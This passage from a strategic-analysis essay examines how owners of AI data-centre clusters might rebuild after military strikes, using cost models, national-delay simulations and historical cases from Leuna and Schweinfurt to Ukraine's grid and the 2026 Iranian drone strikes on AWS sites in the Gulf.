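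The protected site also has a weakness, because it takes a long time to build and nothing works until then. At a hazard of 10% a month, it would have a 9% chance of surviving 24 months of construction, and the owner would spend an average of about $84 billion, including failed attempts, to finish a site that produces $48 billion of value. Protection is worth buying only if the attacker doesn't notice the work, can't damage it, or is unwilling to strike before the site is finished. Pickaxe Mountain shows that a long project can survive in plain view of a hostile air force, but the attacker might have been less patient with a site that was about to change the balance of power.

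### When there is a deadline

An average over many cycles makes sense only if the contest goes on indefinitely and the owner cares as much about later gains as about early ones. Merlevede, Johnson and Holvoet (2019) object to the second assumption, which they say is common in games like FlipIt and conflicts with how economists normally treat choices over time. They add discounting, which gives distant gains and costs less weight than near ones. Discounting makes the protected site less attractive, because its owner pays for two years before getting anything back.

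A race to build powerful AI could impose a deadline, which is more severe than discounting. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, a figure the paper takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Suppose a rival is just starting its takeoff when the owner loses its cluster, and that nothing the owner does after month 18 matters.

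A 12-month rebuild then leaves six months of use before the deadline, worth $6 billion, for a cost of $10 billion. A six-month rebuild leaves 12 months and makes a profit of $2 billion if the site survives to the end. The protected site would open six months after the deadline and waste the whole $20 billion. With a deadline this close, the fast visible rebuild is the better choice even if its survival time is fairly short, because a more durable site would have no later period in which to earn back its cost.

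The stakes may also be a single prize rather than a monthly income. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the first country to control AGI dominates its rival in every field and leaves it with roughly nothing. An owner that believed this and valued the prize at $1 trillion would pay $10 billion for anything that raised its chance of winning by more than one percentage point. It might rebuild a site it expected to lose within months if those months were enough to finish the critical training run, though the attacker would have an equally strong reason to stop it.

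### Saved work, ageing chips and partial damage

Whether a few months of operation are enough to finish a training run depends on checkpoints, which are saved copies of the run's progress. Suppose a run takes nine months and each rebuilt site survives for six. Without checkpoints stored elsewhere, the owner never finishes, however fast it rebuilds. With them, it trains for six months, rebuilds, and trains for three more. It finishes 33 months after the original strike if each rebuild takes 12 months, and 21 months after if each takes six. Cheap copies can therefore make fast rebuilding worthwhile even when it doesn't appear so in a month-by-month accounting. This calculation assumes that the owner saves progress often and that the attacker hasn't found the copies.

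The basic model values a site at $1 billion a month for as long as it stands, which overstates the value of durable sites because their chips age. If a site's monthly value fell by about 30% each year after opening, the protected site would yield only $0.08 billion a month instead of $0.39 billion. The six-month visible rebuild would then need to survive only 14 months, rather than 20, to beat it, assuming each rebuild brings in up-to-date chips at the same price. The protected owner can replace its chips too, and a building with good power and cooling should outlast several generations of them. But the owner has to pay for each generation, so the site's true cost is higher than its construction cost suggests.

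Of the factors considered here, partial damage improves the owner's position most. FlipIt treats the resource as a single thing that one side or the other controls, but a strike may disable only part of a cluster. Suppose each strike does $4 billion of damage instead of $10 billion, and repairs take four months. A site that works for only six months between strikes then gains $0.20 billion a month, or $0.25 billion if the owner cuts the repair time to two months. The same site would lose money at $10 billion a strike, so faster repair is worth paying for only because the damage is limited. An owner with a small budget may do better to separate its halls and keep spare chillers than to hire more builders.

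### Strikes on a whole country's capacity

A national government would care less about one site than about how far strikes could set back all its AI development. A simulation posted on an online forum in 2026, and backed by a longer paper, estimates this for the United States and China. Oscar Delaney, whose estimates of MAIM's chances appeared earlier, mentored the simulation's author.

The author sets a target for the amount of computing a country needs to train an AI system, such as one that outperforms human AI researchers or a superintelligence. The target is in "effective" computing, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, every chip counts double. The author then projects each country's computing capacity. China's share of the world's capacity starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the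 strike, assuming the United States partly closes off imports, smuggling and remote access. The author also estimates how fast algorithms improve, which depends on how much computing power researchers can use. Finally, the author removes the capacity that an attacker destroys and calculates how much later the country reaches its target.

A one-off strike causes only a short delay, even if it destroys 50% to 90% of a country's capacity, because the country adds more capacity each year than it did the year before. As a rough example, suppose capacity doubles every year and a strike destroys 90% of it, but all planned construction continues. Two years later, the country would have 78% of the capacity it had planned and be about four months behind schedule. If the strike had destroyed half, the country would be about two months behind.

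In the simulation, attacks on chip production cause peak delays almost ten times as long, but only if they come early. By the time there is clear evidence that a rival is close to superintelligence, the rival has already installed most of the chips it needs. Combining the two kinds of attack adds little to the peak delay but keeps the attack effective for longer.

The most damaging scenario is a sustained campaign in which the attacker destroys 90% of existing capacity, then 90% of whatever the country adds each month, and also attacks chip production. This slows progress far more than the others because each further loss does more harm when little capacity is left. Yet an attack in the last year before superintelligence does not cause a delay of more than three years in any scenario. The author suggests thinking of strikes in general as a delay of very roughly one to five years and concludes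 that they can't enforce a permanent stalemate. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also questions whether sabotage can deny a rival progress.

The three-year limit depends heavily on the assumption that algorithms keep improving even on a small fraction of the original hardware, and improve very quickly as AI takes over the research. A separate analysis, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, gives this some support. It argues that a tenfold cut in computing would slow software progress by less than a factor of ten and stretch the rest of the takeoff by a roughly constant factor. If that factor were three, an 18-month takeoff would last 54 months, a delay of three years. A cut halfway through would add only 18 months. But the factor is uncertain, and if AI research needs large experiments that only big clusters can run, sustained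 strikes would cause longer delays than in the simulation.

A delay also helps the attacker only if the attacker keeps its own capacity. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a simulation in which two countries each build up their computing, power, water, data and workforce, and each can damage the other's. The simulation's author thinks a Chinese strike would probably bring a proportionate American response and leave China further behind than before.

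### Pooling the surviving chips

A struck country's government could take over surviving chips and give them to the leading developer rather than wait for new buildings. In the simulation, the developer gets 90% of the country's remaining capacity and 90% of all later additions, and uses all of it for AI research. If the government does this in the same month as a combined strike on data centres and chip production, it nearly cancels the delay from the strike.

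A strike can leave the leading developer with more chips for research than it had before, because it normally has only a modest share of the country's chips and uses many of those to serve customers. Suppose it has 25% of national capacity and uses 37% of that for customers, the share the simulation assumes at the start. Its research then uses about 16% of the country's chips. If a strike destroys 80% of the national total and the government gives the developer 90% of what is left, its research gets 18% of the original total, slightly more than before. If the strike destroys 90%, its research gets 9%, a little over half of what it had.

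A limited strike could speed up the project it was meant to slow if it frightened the government into pooling chips. That is a serious problem for an attacker that hopes limited strikes will be less provocative. Pooling also makes rebuilding quickly less valuable, because the developer can work on borrowed chips in the meantime.

Pooling would probably work less well in practice than in the simulation. The chips would be of different types, in different places and under contract to other companies, and distant sites are awkward to network for a single large training run. The chips could still be used for much of AI research, which includes many small experiments. Moving them into one hall would solve the networking problem but create a new target.

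The number of targets matters too. The simulation's author estimates that a few dozen sites hold most of a country's capacity. The real number may be higher, since the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database held less than half of the world's capacity. An attacker that missed the smaller sites would leave the country more capacity to pool.

### Who would pay for the new construction?

All the simulation's delays assume that the defender keeps building on its original schedule, whatever the cost, and the results are very sensitive to this assumption. It requires the country only to continue its planned construction, not to replace what it lost. Even so, the author acknowledges that investors and insurers would be reluctant to put billions of dollars into likely targets, and that the government might have to replace their money.

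The same calculation as before shows how sensitive the value of fast replacement is to what happens after a strike. Capacity would double every year under the original plan, but a single strike destroys 90% of it, and only part of the planned construction then goes ahead.

| Planned construction that goes ahead | Capacity after two years, compared with the plan | Months behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
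| 100% | 78% | 4 |
| 50% | 40% | 16 |
| 25% | 21% | 27 |
| 10% | 10% | 40 |

The delay in the last row would be the same if all the construction went ahead and the attacker destroyed 90% of it. Frightened investors could therefore cause as much delay as a sustained bombing campaign, without the attacker spending or risking anything more. These delays are for hardware alone, and software improvements would shorten them. Even so, a one-off strike has a small effect in the simulation largely because of the assumption that nobody stops building.

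How far investment would fall is uncertain, and the strikes in the Gulf, discussed below, are the only direct evidence so far. The United States may be more exposed than its wealth suggests because, according to Defense.info, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 relies on the hundreds of billions of dollars of private capital already going into American AI infrastructure. If investors stopped providing that money after an attack, the government would have to pay for infrastructure it had never planned to fund.

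Money may not be enough to rebuild quickly. CNAS (2026) reports that power for data centres was the most common limit on AI computing in 2024 and 2025, but that the tightest limit is now chip production. New chip factories take years to build, so chip production will probably remain the tightest limit for at least another year. An owner could put up a new hall in six months and then have to wait for accelerators. A government could shorten that wait by moving the owner to the front of the queue, but the chips would come from other buyers, so the country as a whole would recover no faster.

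Pooling could make the funding problem worse. In the simulation, the leading developer uses all the pooled chips for research, so the chips would stop earning money from customers just when private investors were deciding whether to continue. A government would find it hard to keep pooling chips while relying on companies to pay for new ones. Military use would add to the danger. Defense.info notes that once a data centre contributes meaningfully to military activity, having commercial work in the same building becomes a liability. A company whose surviving site had just joined a national AI project would have good reason to expect the next strike to hit that site.

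## Repair under repeated bombing in two wars

Taleghan 2 has been through one full cycle of rebuilding and restrike. Leuna, a German plant that made fuel from coal, shut down nine times in less than eleven months. Long wars include enough of these cycles to show how rebuild time and survival time change as attacks continue.

In one respect, a cluster struck in peacetime would be in less danger of another strike than the targets in these cases. The attackers were already fighting an all-out war, as Israel was when it bombed Taleghan 2 again, so their losses from striking again were mostly aircraft, crews and munitions.

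### Leuna

The Leuna works lay near Merseburg in eastern Germany and covered about three square kilometres, a little less than Stargate Abilene. It employed about 33,000 people and was the largest of the synthetic-oil plants that supplied most of Germany's aviation fuel. It also made a third of the country's synthetic nitrogen, which was needed to make explosives.

In November 1944 the US government set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey to assess what the bombing had achieved. Its teams examined bombed plants and their records, often close behind the front. The Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) counts 22 attacks on Leuna. *The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical Industry* (2012), which appears to reproduce the work of the Survey's oil specialists, includes a log of 21 of them.

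| Raid | Days since the previous raid | Output just before the raid (% of normal) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | – | 96 |
| 28 May | 16 | 8 |
| 7 July | 40 | 76 |
| 20 July | 13 | 53 |
| 28 and 29 July | 8 | 35 |
| Five raids, 24 August to 7 October | 2 to 26 | 0 |
| 2 November | 26 | 20 |
| 8 November | 6 | 20 |
| 21 November | 13 | 28 |
| 25 and 30 November | 4 and 5 | 0 |
| 6 December | 6 | 8 |
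| Night of 6 December, and 12 December | Under 1, and 5 | 0 |
| 14 January 1945 | 33 | 15 |
| 4 April | 80 | 20 |

At first the plant recovered fast. Several thousand men had it partly running about ten days after the first raid. It recovered best in the 40 days after the second raid, when the Allied bombers were busy with the invasion of Normandy.

Most of the damage was to pipes and cables. The first raid broke the steam lines in more than 100 places, the water lines in more than 50 and the power cables in about 100. Leuna had 65 gas generators and many compressors running in parallel, so it could lose several and keep working, but they all needed steam, water and electricity. Repairing the lines took a lot of labour but little special equipment. An AI cluster has a similar layout, with thousands of interchangeable racks that depend on shared power and cooling. If only the shared systems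 fail, its owner can hope to restore it as quickly as Leuna recovered from its first raids.

Those recoveries became slower. After the raid of 28 May, the plant was expected to need 22 days to return to 70% of capacity. The estimate rose to 180 days after the raid of 24 August and 270 days after that of 14 January. The later raids had wrecked boilers, generators and compressors as well as pipes, and had damaged the workshops Leuna needed for repairs. Winter slowed the work further. Unexploded bombs also caused delays. After one attack, removing 142 of them took 17 days, according to *The nine lives of Leuna* (Torrey, 1945).

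The simple model of recurring strikes used a fixed rebuild time, which is too optimistic if Leuna is typical. Repairs there slowed as the bombing continued, so an owner who planned from the first repair would have expected far too much of later ones. Forty days without a raid in early summer 1944 restored three-quarters of normal output, while 80 days in early 1945 restored only a fifth.

Leuna averaged 9% of capacity over the eleven months from the first attack to the end, which amounts to about one month's normal output. The share of time in operation would greatly overstate the plant's output, because it often ran at a fifth of its capacity or less.

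The sources disagree about Leuna's output in the last months of the war. According to the Survey, the plant held output at 15% of capacity from January until nearly the end of the war. The log shows that the 14 January raid stopped production completely, and Torrey puts the shutdown at more than five weeks. The log is probably more reliable because it follows the plant raid by raid, but output was very low in both accounts.

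The Allies damaged the Leuna plant faster than the Germans could repair it, but this took 6,552 bomber sorties and 18,328 tons of bombs, of which only about a tenth landed inside the plant. They succeeded because they had enough aircraft and bombs to keep attacking despite missing so often.

### How the Allies timed the next raid

Allied planners followed German repairs mainly through aerial photographs. They sent bombers back as a plant approached full production, according to the Air University History Office's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production*. Decoded messages also helped. *BDA* (Ehlers, 2005), a history of how the Allies assessed bomb damage, describes one from July 1944 in which the general who ran the air defences of the Romanian refineries at Ploesti reported a raid's damage to particular components to Berlin and estimated roughly how many days repairs would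 take.

A committee in London collected this evidence in a weekly bulletin. In mid-August 1944 it warned that a strong recovery in German oil production was imminent, and it asked for attacks on every plant about to restart. In the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, the bombers had put all ten major oil plants out of action by the end of September. After that they made occasional "policing" raids when a plant seemed ready to resume production.

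This strategy of waiting until a site is nearly ready depended on good information. Ehlers, citing the committee's bulletin, writes that Leuna was back in production by mid-August, but the plant's log shows no output between the late July raids and the next raid on 24 August. The Germans had hoped to bring output back to 20% within 17 days of the July raids, so the committee may have seen repair work and overestimated its progress.

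By the end of August the committee had changed its advice and wanted the air forces to hit important plants again without waiting for confirmation that they had restarted. By mid-October this was settled policy, according to *Autumn Assault On Germany*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces. Reconnaissance could no longer keep up with the bombing. Cloud, camouflage and artificial smoke hid the plants, and many reconnaissance aircraft failed to return, probably because German jets shot them down.

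Striking an idle plant gave mixed results. The Allies bombed Leuna three times in September, when it was producing nothing. The first raid did not delay the Germans' plan to restart production, the second delayed it by four weeks, and the third by one. Gaining about five weeks this way was worthwhile only because the Allies had bombers to spare.

This limits how much the owner of a struck cluster gains by hiding how far rebuilding has progressed. A canopy like the one over Taleghan 2 is useful against an attacker that must avoid wasting strikes, but an attacker without that constraint may respond to uncertainty by attacking more often.

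### The Geilenberg programme

After the first raids on the fuel plants, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, put Edmund Geilenberg in charge of restoring them and gave him first claim on labour and materials. As many as 350,000 people worked for Geilenberg on repairs, dispersal and underground construction. Most were foreign slave labourers, according to *The Strategic Bomber Strikes Ahead*, another chapter of the official history. The programme is therefore a poor guide to how fast a country could rebuild with paid workers who are free to leave a site under repeated attack.

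Geilenberg's crews usually had a wrecked plant running again within four to six weeks, faster than Allied commanders had thought possible. The bombers often needed several missions to wreck it again, and in the meantime the Germans could extract a few thousand tons of fuel. But there were too many raids for repairs to keep up, and the synthetic plants' output fell from about 310,000 tons of fuel a month when the campaign began to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. For a short time that month, apparently no oil installation in German territory was working. By the end of September, Allied intelligence believed that three of the 91 installations still in German hands were in full production and 28 in partial production.

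Speer told Hitler in late July that the enemy kept destroying plants shortly after they restarted. The repair crews reportedly had a saying that they finished rebuilding one day and the bombers came back the next.

The supply of aviation fuel recovered modestly in the autumn, from 7,000 tons in September to 39,200 in November, about a quarter of the May level. The Allies feared that a few weeks without raids might let German oil production return to 60% of normal. Production never reached that level, and by then Germany had used up most of its reserves. When its army attacked through the Ardennes in December, it was counting on capturing Allied fuel.

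Repairs did not get ahead of the bombing here, even with almost unlimited priority. The synthetic fuel plants were huge, interconnected works that were hard to break up, and both dispersal and underground construction were still incomplete when the war ended, about a year after Geilenberg started. A state that plans to bury its clusters only after losing one could also finish too late.

Sites that were already small and scattered held out longer. Germany also got motor fuel from benzol, a by-product of the ovens that turn coal into coke. The benzol plants were small and hard to pick out among the other buildings of the Ruhr cities, and the Allies hadn't thought them worth attacking until the autumn. In November they provided most of the oil Germany still produced, though British bombing was closing them down by the end of that month. Germany already had these plants when the large ones failed,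 and hadn't scattered them for protection. A country that has lost its biggest cluster may similarly still have chips in dozens of ordinary data centres.

The raids also stopped factories that they didn't hit. A synthetic rubber plant at Hüls closed for a month after an attack in June 1943 and returned to full production after seven months. But it ran on gas from synthetic oil plants in the Ruhr, and when bombing put those out of action in the summer of 1944, its output fell again. The biggest rubber plant, at Schkopau, stopped because it depended on hydrogen from Leuna. A fully repaired cluster could likewise be unable to run if a strike on a power station or gas pipeline cut off its supply.

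### Schweinfurt

The ball-bearing factories around Schweinfurt, in Bavaria, made about half of Germany's bearings, which almost every machine with moving parts needs. American bombers attacked the factories on 17 August 1943, and in September production was down to 35% of its earlier level. A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage.

The Americans then stayed away for four months because they were losing too many aircraft. They lost 36 of 200 bombers (18%) on the first raid and 62 of 228 (27%) on the second, when another 138 were damaged. At Leuna, where fighters could escort the bombers all the way, the losses Torrey reports come to about 2%.

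Germany used the pause to put one official in charge of the recovery, with power to requisition workers and materials, and to begin moving production to other places. Bombs had damaged the buildings much more than the machines inside, so many of the machines could be used again. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearings, and factories drew on large stocks. By the autumn of 1944 production was back to its pre-raid level. That October, 329 bombers dropped 820 tons on Schweinfurt in the heaviest raid up to then, wrecking many buildings without seriously interfering with production. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks on the bearing industry had measurably affected essential war production.

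Repair was faster than attack at Schweinfurt, in large part because of the four-month gap. It also helped that German users of bearings could draw on stocks for a while, and that a machine tool can work in any suitable building, whereas much of Leuna was useless once cut off from the rest of the plant. An owner can move surviving racks of accelerators, as with machine tools, but racks are far more delicate than a lathe, and few are likely to survive the collapse of a hall.

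The aircraft industry recovered in much the same way. In one week in late February 1944, the Americans dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on its factories. The German air force still accepted more aircraft in March than in January, partly because the industry had a lot of idle capacity and partly because a special staff split production into small units that bombers could seldom find. Acceptances of fighters kept rising until September. By then there wasn't enough fuel to fly them or to train pilots properly. Scattering the factories had protected aircraft production, but the aircraft all still depended on the same few fuel plants.

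### The V-1 launch sites

In 1943 Germany began building launch sites in northern France for the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft with an explosive warhead. Nearly a hundred were of the first type, which the Allies called "ski sites" because each had long storage buildings that curved at one end like a ski. The layout was easy to recognise from the air, and Allied bombers spent the winter wrecking the sites.

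The Germans then designed a simpler site. It had few permanent buildings, used prefabricated parts, and fitted in among farms and woods. They kept doing some repair work at the old ski sites, apparently to persuade the Allies that these still mattered. It is hard to say how many extra bombs this attracted, because the Allies would have had reason to keep bombing the ski sites anyway. The first V-1s fired at London, in June 1944, came from the simpler sites.

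Heavy construction fared worse. Germany worked from September 1943 to April 1944 on an enormous concrete bunker at Siracourt for storing and launching V-1s, but intensive bombing kept it from ever operating.

Germany built new V-1 launch sites faster than bombing destroyed them, although it did not repair the original sites that quickly. The bombing delayed the start of the V-1 campaign, but Germany still launched more than 9,000 of the weapons. It could keep replacing sites because a launch site needed little more than a ramp and a few small buildings, so a new one was cheaper and quicker to build than an old one was to repair. The owner of a cluster can't switch to a simpler replacement, since a new cluster needs the same chips and roughly as much electricity.

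The V-1 sites also helped Germany indirectly by diverting bombers. In late June 1944, during Leuna's best recovery, the main American bomber force in England was mostly bombing V-weapon sites and French airfields and bridges. Leuna also had dummy plants nearby, and on several of the first eight raids, more bombs fell on them than on the real works. A cluster's owner might similarly divert strikes by doing visible work on a ruined hall it doesn't intend to use, though this would make the whole area a target for longer.

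### Ukraine's power stations

Russia began systematically attacking Ukraine's electricity supply in October 2022. In the first winter it aimed mainly at the high-voltage grid, especially the large transformers that connect power stations to cities. Ukrainian crews rerouted power around the damage and installed spare transformers, some of them from abroad. By April 2023 the country had enough electricity to start exporting again.

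In the spring of 2024, Russia concentrated its strikes on the power stations themselves. In June, President Volodymyr Zelensky said the strikes had destroyed nine gigawatts of generating capacity, half of the previous winter's peak demand. Centrenergo, a state-owned company, had lost its large Trypilska plant near Kyiv in a single attack in April. Over the next year and a half it restored some capacity at its stations, but in November 2025 it announced that new strikes had undone that work and cut its output to zero.

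Ukraine added protection as it made repairs. Crews put wire cages of stone, and later concrete shelters, around important transformers. These protect much better against drones and flying fragments than against a direct hit by a heavy missile, and a coal-fired power station is too big to enclose. Ukraine also installed small gas-fired generators, solar panels and batteries at hospitals, waterworks and other places that can't do without power. A generator that serves one hospital is a poor target for an expensive missile. But small units add capacity slowly, and the country still got more than half of its electricity from three nuclear power stations. In January 2026 Zelensky announced a state of emergency in the energy sector after strikes left thousands of apartment buildings in Kyiv without heating.

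Repair kept up with the attacks on the grid in the first winter, but not with the later attacks on the big thermal stations. Engineers can store a spare transformer or borrow one from another country, but a ruined turbine hall takes much longer to restore. After 2023 Russia also had far more drones to send, while Ukraine was short of air-defence missiles.

A large AI cluster in a country under this kind of attack would be at risk of losing power even if nobody struck the cluster itself. It needs as much power as a city, and a government rationing electricity would probably cut off the cluster before homes and hospitals. On-site gas turbines would help as long as the gas supply lasted.

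### A Russian refinery

Ukraine has responded with long-range drone attacks on Russian oil refineries, including the one at Tuapse on the Black Sea. A drone attack in January 2024 stopped that refinery, and repairs took about three months. It restarted that spring but ran for only a few weeks before another attack shut it down in May.

The attacker risked far less than the Americans had in 1943, when they stopped bombing Schweinfurt because they were losing dozens of bombers and hundreds of men in each raid. A drone carries no crew and costs a tiny fraction of what a refinery loses in a month idle. Russia could also do little to hide a refinery that had been in the same place for decades, and sanctions made some Western replacement parts harder to get.

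In those months, Ukraine damaged the Tuapse refinery faster than Russia could repair it. Russia as a whole coped better, because it normally refines far more oil than it uses at home and could make up part of the loss at other plants. As Ukraine struck more refineries in 2025, that spare capacity shrank, and some Russian regions ran short of petrol.

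## The data centres struck in the Gulf in 2026

Cheap long-range drones have damaged data centres too. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone started a fire at a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The building belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents computing power and storage to banks, governments and other companies. Within a day AWS had lost a second site in the UAE and one in Bahrain. eWeek's *Iran Conflict Escalation Disrupts Amazon’s Middle East Cloud Operations* cites a Reuters report that this was the first time military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data centre.

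Iran hit AWS sites in Bahrain again in April and July, so AWS has had to attempt repairs at sites that Iran could still strike. The sites provided ordinary cloud services, but this is the closest real case so far to a struck AI cluster.

### Dates and counts

AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones. Each zone has one or more data centres and is some distance from the other zones. The UAE and Bahrain each had a region with three zones.

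The times in the table are in UTC, four hours behind the UAE and three behind Bahrain. The early March times come from AWS (2026), the company's public log of the outage. The July dates come from ACLED, an organisation that records armed conflicts, as reported in Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon*.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
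| 1 March, about 12:30 | UAE, first zone | Drone hits a data centre and starts a fire |
| 2 March, about 06:00 | UAE, second zone | Service fails after a direct hit |
| 2 March, about 06:00 | Bahrain, first zone | Service fails after a drone strikes nearby |
| 23–24 March | Bahrain | Drones in the area disrupt service |
| 1 April | Bahrain | Iranian strike damages an AWS site |
| April | Bahrain, second zone | Service fails and the whole region goes offline |
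| 18 and 21 July | Askar, Bahrain | Iran hits a telecoms company's data centre that houses AWS equipment |
| 22 and 24 July | Zallaq, Bahrain | Iran hits another AWS site |

News reports disagree about some details. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* dates both UAE hits to Sunday 1 March, but the second zone failed on Monday morning UAE time, which was still Sunday night at Amazon's headquarters in Seattle. The disruption of 23–24 March never appeared on the AWS dashboard as a new event, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). The 1 April strike probably knocked out Bahrain's second zone, though AWS has said only that the zone was lost in April.

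*AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) refers to an attack on 30 April. AWS posted a notice that day, but an Amazon spokesperson confirmed that the notice was about the March damage, according to *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (Arab News).

Counts differ because some reports count only AWS sites. The usual figure of three refers to the sites damaged in the first two days. By August, Goldman counted at least five data centres that Iran or the United States had attacked. Two AWS sites in the UAE, two in Bahrain and one in Iran would make five. The Iranian site is probably the Tehran data centre linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for Iran's armed forces. CSIS reports that a strike hit this data centre on 11 March. That total would leave out a damaged site belonging to the developer Pure Data Centre Group.

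### From a power cut to a permanent loss

AWS at first described the fire in the UAE as a local power problem. The fire department had cut off both the mains supply and the backup generators, and AWS needed permission to turn them back on. It told customers that recovery was "multiple hours away". Backup generators would not keep an AI cluster running either if firefighters had to shut them down.

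After the second zone failed, AWS changed its recovery estimate to at least a day, because it had to repair buildings, cooling and power systems and keep its staff safe. Late on 2 March, US time, it disclosed that drones had caused the damage. They had damaged the buildings' structure and disrupted their power supply, and in some cases firefighting water had done further damage. AWS now expected a "prolonged" recovery.

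Tom's Hardware's *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai* reports that an internal memo in April described several zones as "hard down", or completely unavailable. On 30 April AWS said restoring normal operations in the UAE would take several months, and suspended the relevant billing there.

On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strike, AWS announced that it could not restore the data and other resources held only in the first UAE zone. It also could not restore anything held only in the Bahrain region, where, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, it had "exhausted every option".

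AWS at first treated the damage in the UAE as a power cut, but it ended up permanently losing data. It hasn't said how many servers the strikes destroyed, and some may still work even where the data is gone. But a cluster owner that based its rebuilding plan on its first damage report could easily choose the wrong plan.

The third UAE zone was working normally in early March, apart from services that depended on the other two. By September AWS listed it among the affected zones, without explaining why. By 13 November, more than eight months after the first strike, AWS had added nothing further to its UAE log. SpaceXAI built its first cluster in less than half that time.

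### Why neighbouring zones were not enough

AWS keeps the zones in a region within 100 kilometres of one another, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). At that distance they can exchange data almost instantly, so customers can run the same service in several zones and keep it running if one zone fails.

The main AWS storage service can run without any one zone, so it kept working normally on the first day after the first UAE site went offline. When the second site failed about 17 hours later, customers could no longer reliably save or retrieve files.

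A simplified storage scheme shows why the second loss is so much worse. Suppose the operator splits a file into two halves, stores each half in a separate zone, and stores the sum of the halves in a third. It can reconstruct the file from any two zones, but not from one. A complete copy in every zone would survive two losses but take up twice as much space.

Many of the region's other services depended on the impaired storage, and customers could not start new virtual machines in the surviving zone. The web page and command-line tools that customers use to manage their systems were also disrupted. By 3 March, AWS had changed its software so that customers could save and retrieve new files. Full access to older files required repairs to the damaged infrastructure.

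Separate zones protect well against accidents, which rarely strike two places at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three zones has an independent 1% chance of failing in an accident in a given year. The chance that at least two fail that year is about 0.03%. Then add a 1% annual chance of a war in which the attacker has a 50% chance of knocking out each zone, again independently. In such a war, the attacker would have a 50% chance of disabling at least two zones, so the war adds a risk of 0.5% a year, almost 17 times the risk from accidents.

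The zones are far enough apart to protect data from a fire, but a drone that can cross the Gulf can reach all three about as easily as one. The distance between them therefore does little against an attacker prepared to strike more than once.

### Customers who moved in time

AWS first told customers to use the other zones. After the second UAE zone failed, it told them to restore their systems in other regions, ideally in Europe. By 3 March it was urging all customers with workloads in the Middle East to move them to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific.

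Customers with copies elsewhere could recover quickly. Kong, a company whose software manages traffic between computer programs, had restored part of its Middle East service on a read-only system by the evening of 2 March, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). That was about 14 hours after the second UAE zone failed.

Customers in the Bahrain region had about a month between the damage to the first zone and the loss of the second. Most moved out in that time, but the rest could not once the region went offline. The database company MongoDB warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that there was no way to recover data held only in Bahrain.

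An AI developer could save its most valuable files much faster. At ten gigabits per second, copying the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-weight model takes about 27 minutes. But the connection has to be working, and the copy has to go to another region, because a developer that kept its only spare copy in a neighbouring zone could lose the model along with the cluster.

### Was Iran attacking the repairs?

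AWS was trying to restore its first Bahrain zone when Iran struck again on 1 April. No public evidence shows that the repairs prompted the attack. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had threatened American technology companies across the region the day before. The strike therefore looks like part of a continuing campaign.

Iran had been publishing such threats for weeks. CSIS reports that its list of 29 targets, which appeared on 11 March, included five facilities owned by AWS, five by Microsoft and six by IBM. Google, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir owned the rest. Iran later threatened Apple, Meta, Tesla and Boeing as well, according to Republic World's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes*. Such broad lists give an owner little idea of which site Iran will hit or when.

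The July strikes are even harder to explain as a response to repairs. The Bahrain region had been offline since April, and the AWS status page showed no new disruption after the attack of 21 July, according to BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure*. An attacker waiting for the site to come back online would have had no reason to strike yet. The trade publication Capacity reported that the Guards described the attack as retaliation for an American strike at Darkhovin, where Iran is building a nuclear power station. The Guards also said that Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence.

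The strikes may still have set back recovery by destroying equipment that AWS had hoped to save. Satellite images confirm damage at both Askar and Zallaq but do not establish its extent. The US government had asked two American satellite companies to limit what they released about the region, so independent analysts had to rely on coarser European images. As a result, the best public images came from the Guards, and Iran evidently had another source of sharp pictures.

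As at Taleghan 2, the danger to a damaged site depended on the wider war, since the July strikes came only after the April ceasefire broke down.

Iran's motives limit what the case can show about a race to build powerful AI. Iran wanted to hurt the Gulf economies and punish a supplier to the American military, and nothing suggests that it was trying to delay a particular AI model. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that it is unclear whether the first Bahrain drone was even aimed at the data centre. No physical attack on a frontier training cluster is publicly known. A rival attacking one to gain time would have much more reason than Iran to monitor the repairs.

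### Insurers and investors

Pure Data Centre Group, a London-based developer, reportedly paused all its investment in Middle Eastern projects after an Iranian missile or drone damaged one of its sites. The company operates or is developing more than a gigawatt of capacity across Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Its chief executive, Gary Wojtaszek, said nobody would commit new money on a large scale until the situation settled down, according to Developments Today's *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom*.

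Insurance is part of the reason. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told Goldman that some insurers were unwilling to take on certain risks and that some clients were reconsidering their projects. Clients who can get cover still can't pass all of the risk to an insurer. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, the head of the American power company Constellation asked who would insure a $20 billion Gulf facility against a $5,000 drone. A drone that cheap would be unlikely to destroy the whole site, but the AWS fires show that it might cause serious losses without doing so.

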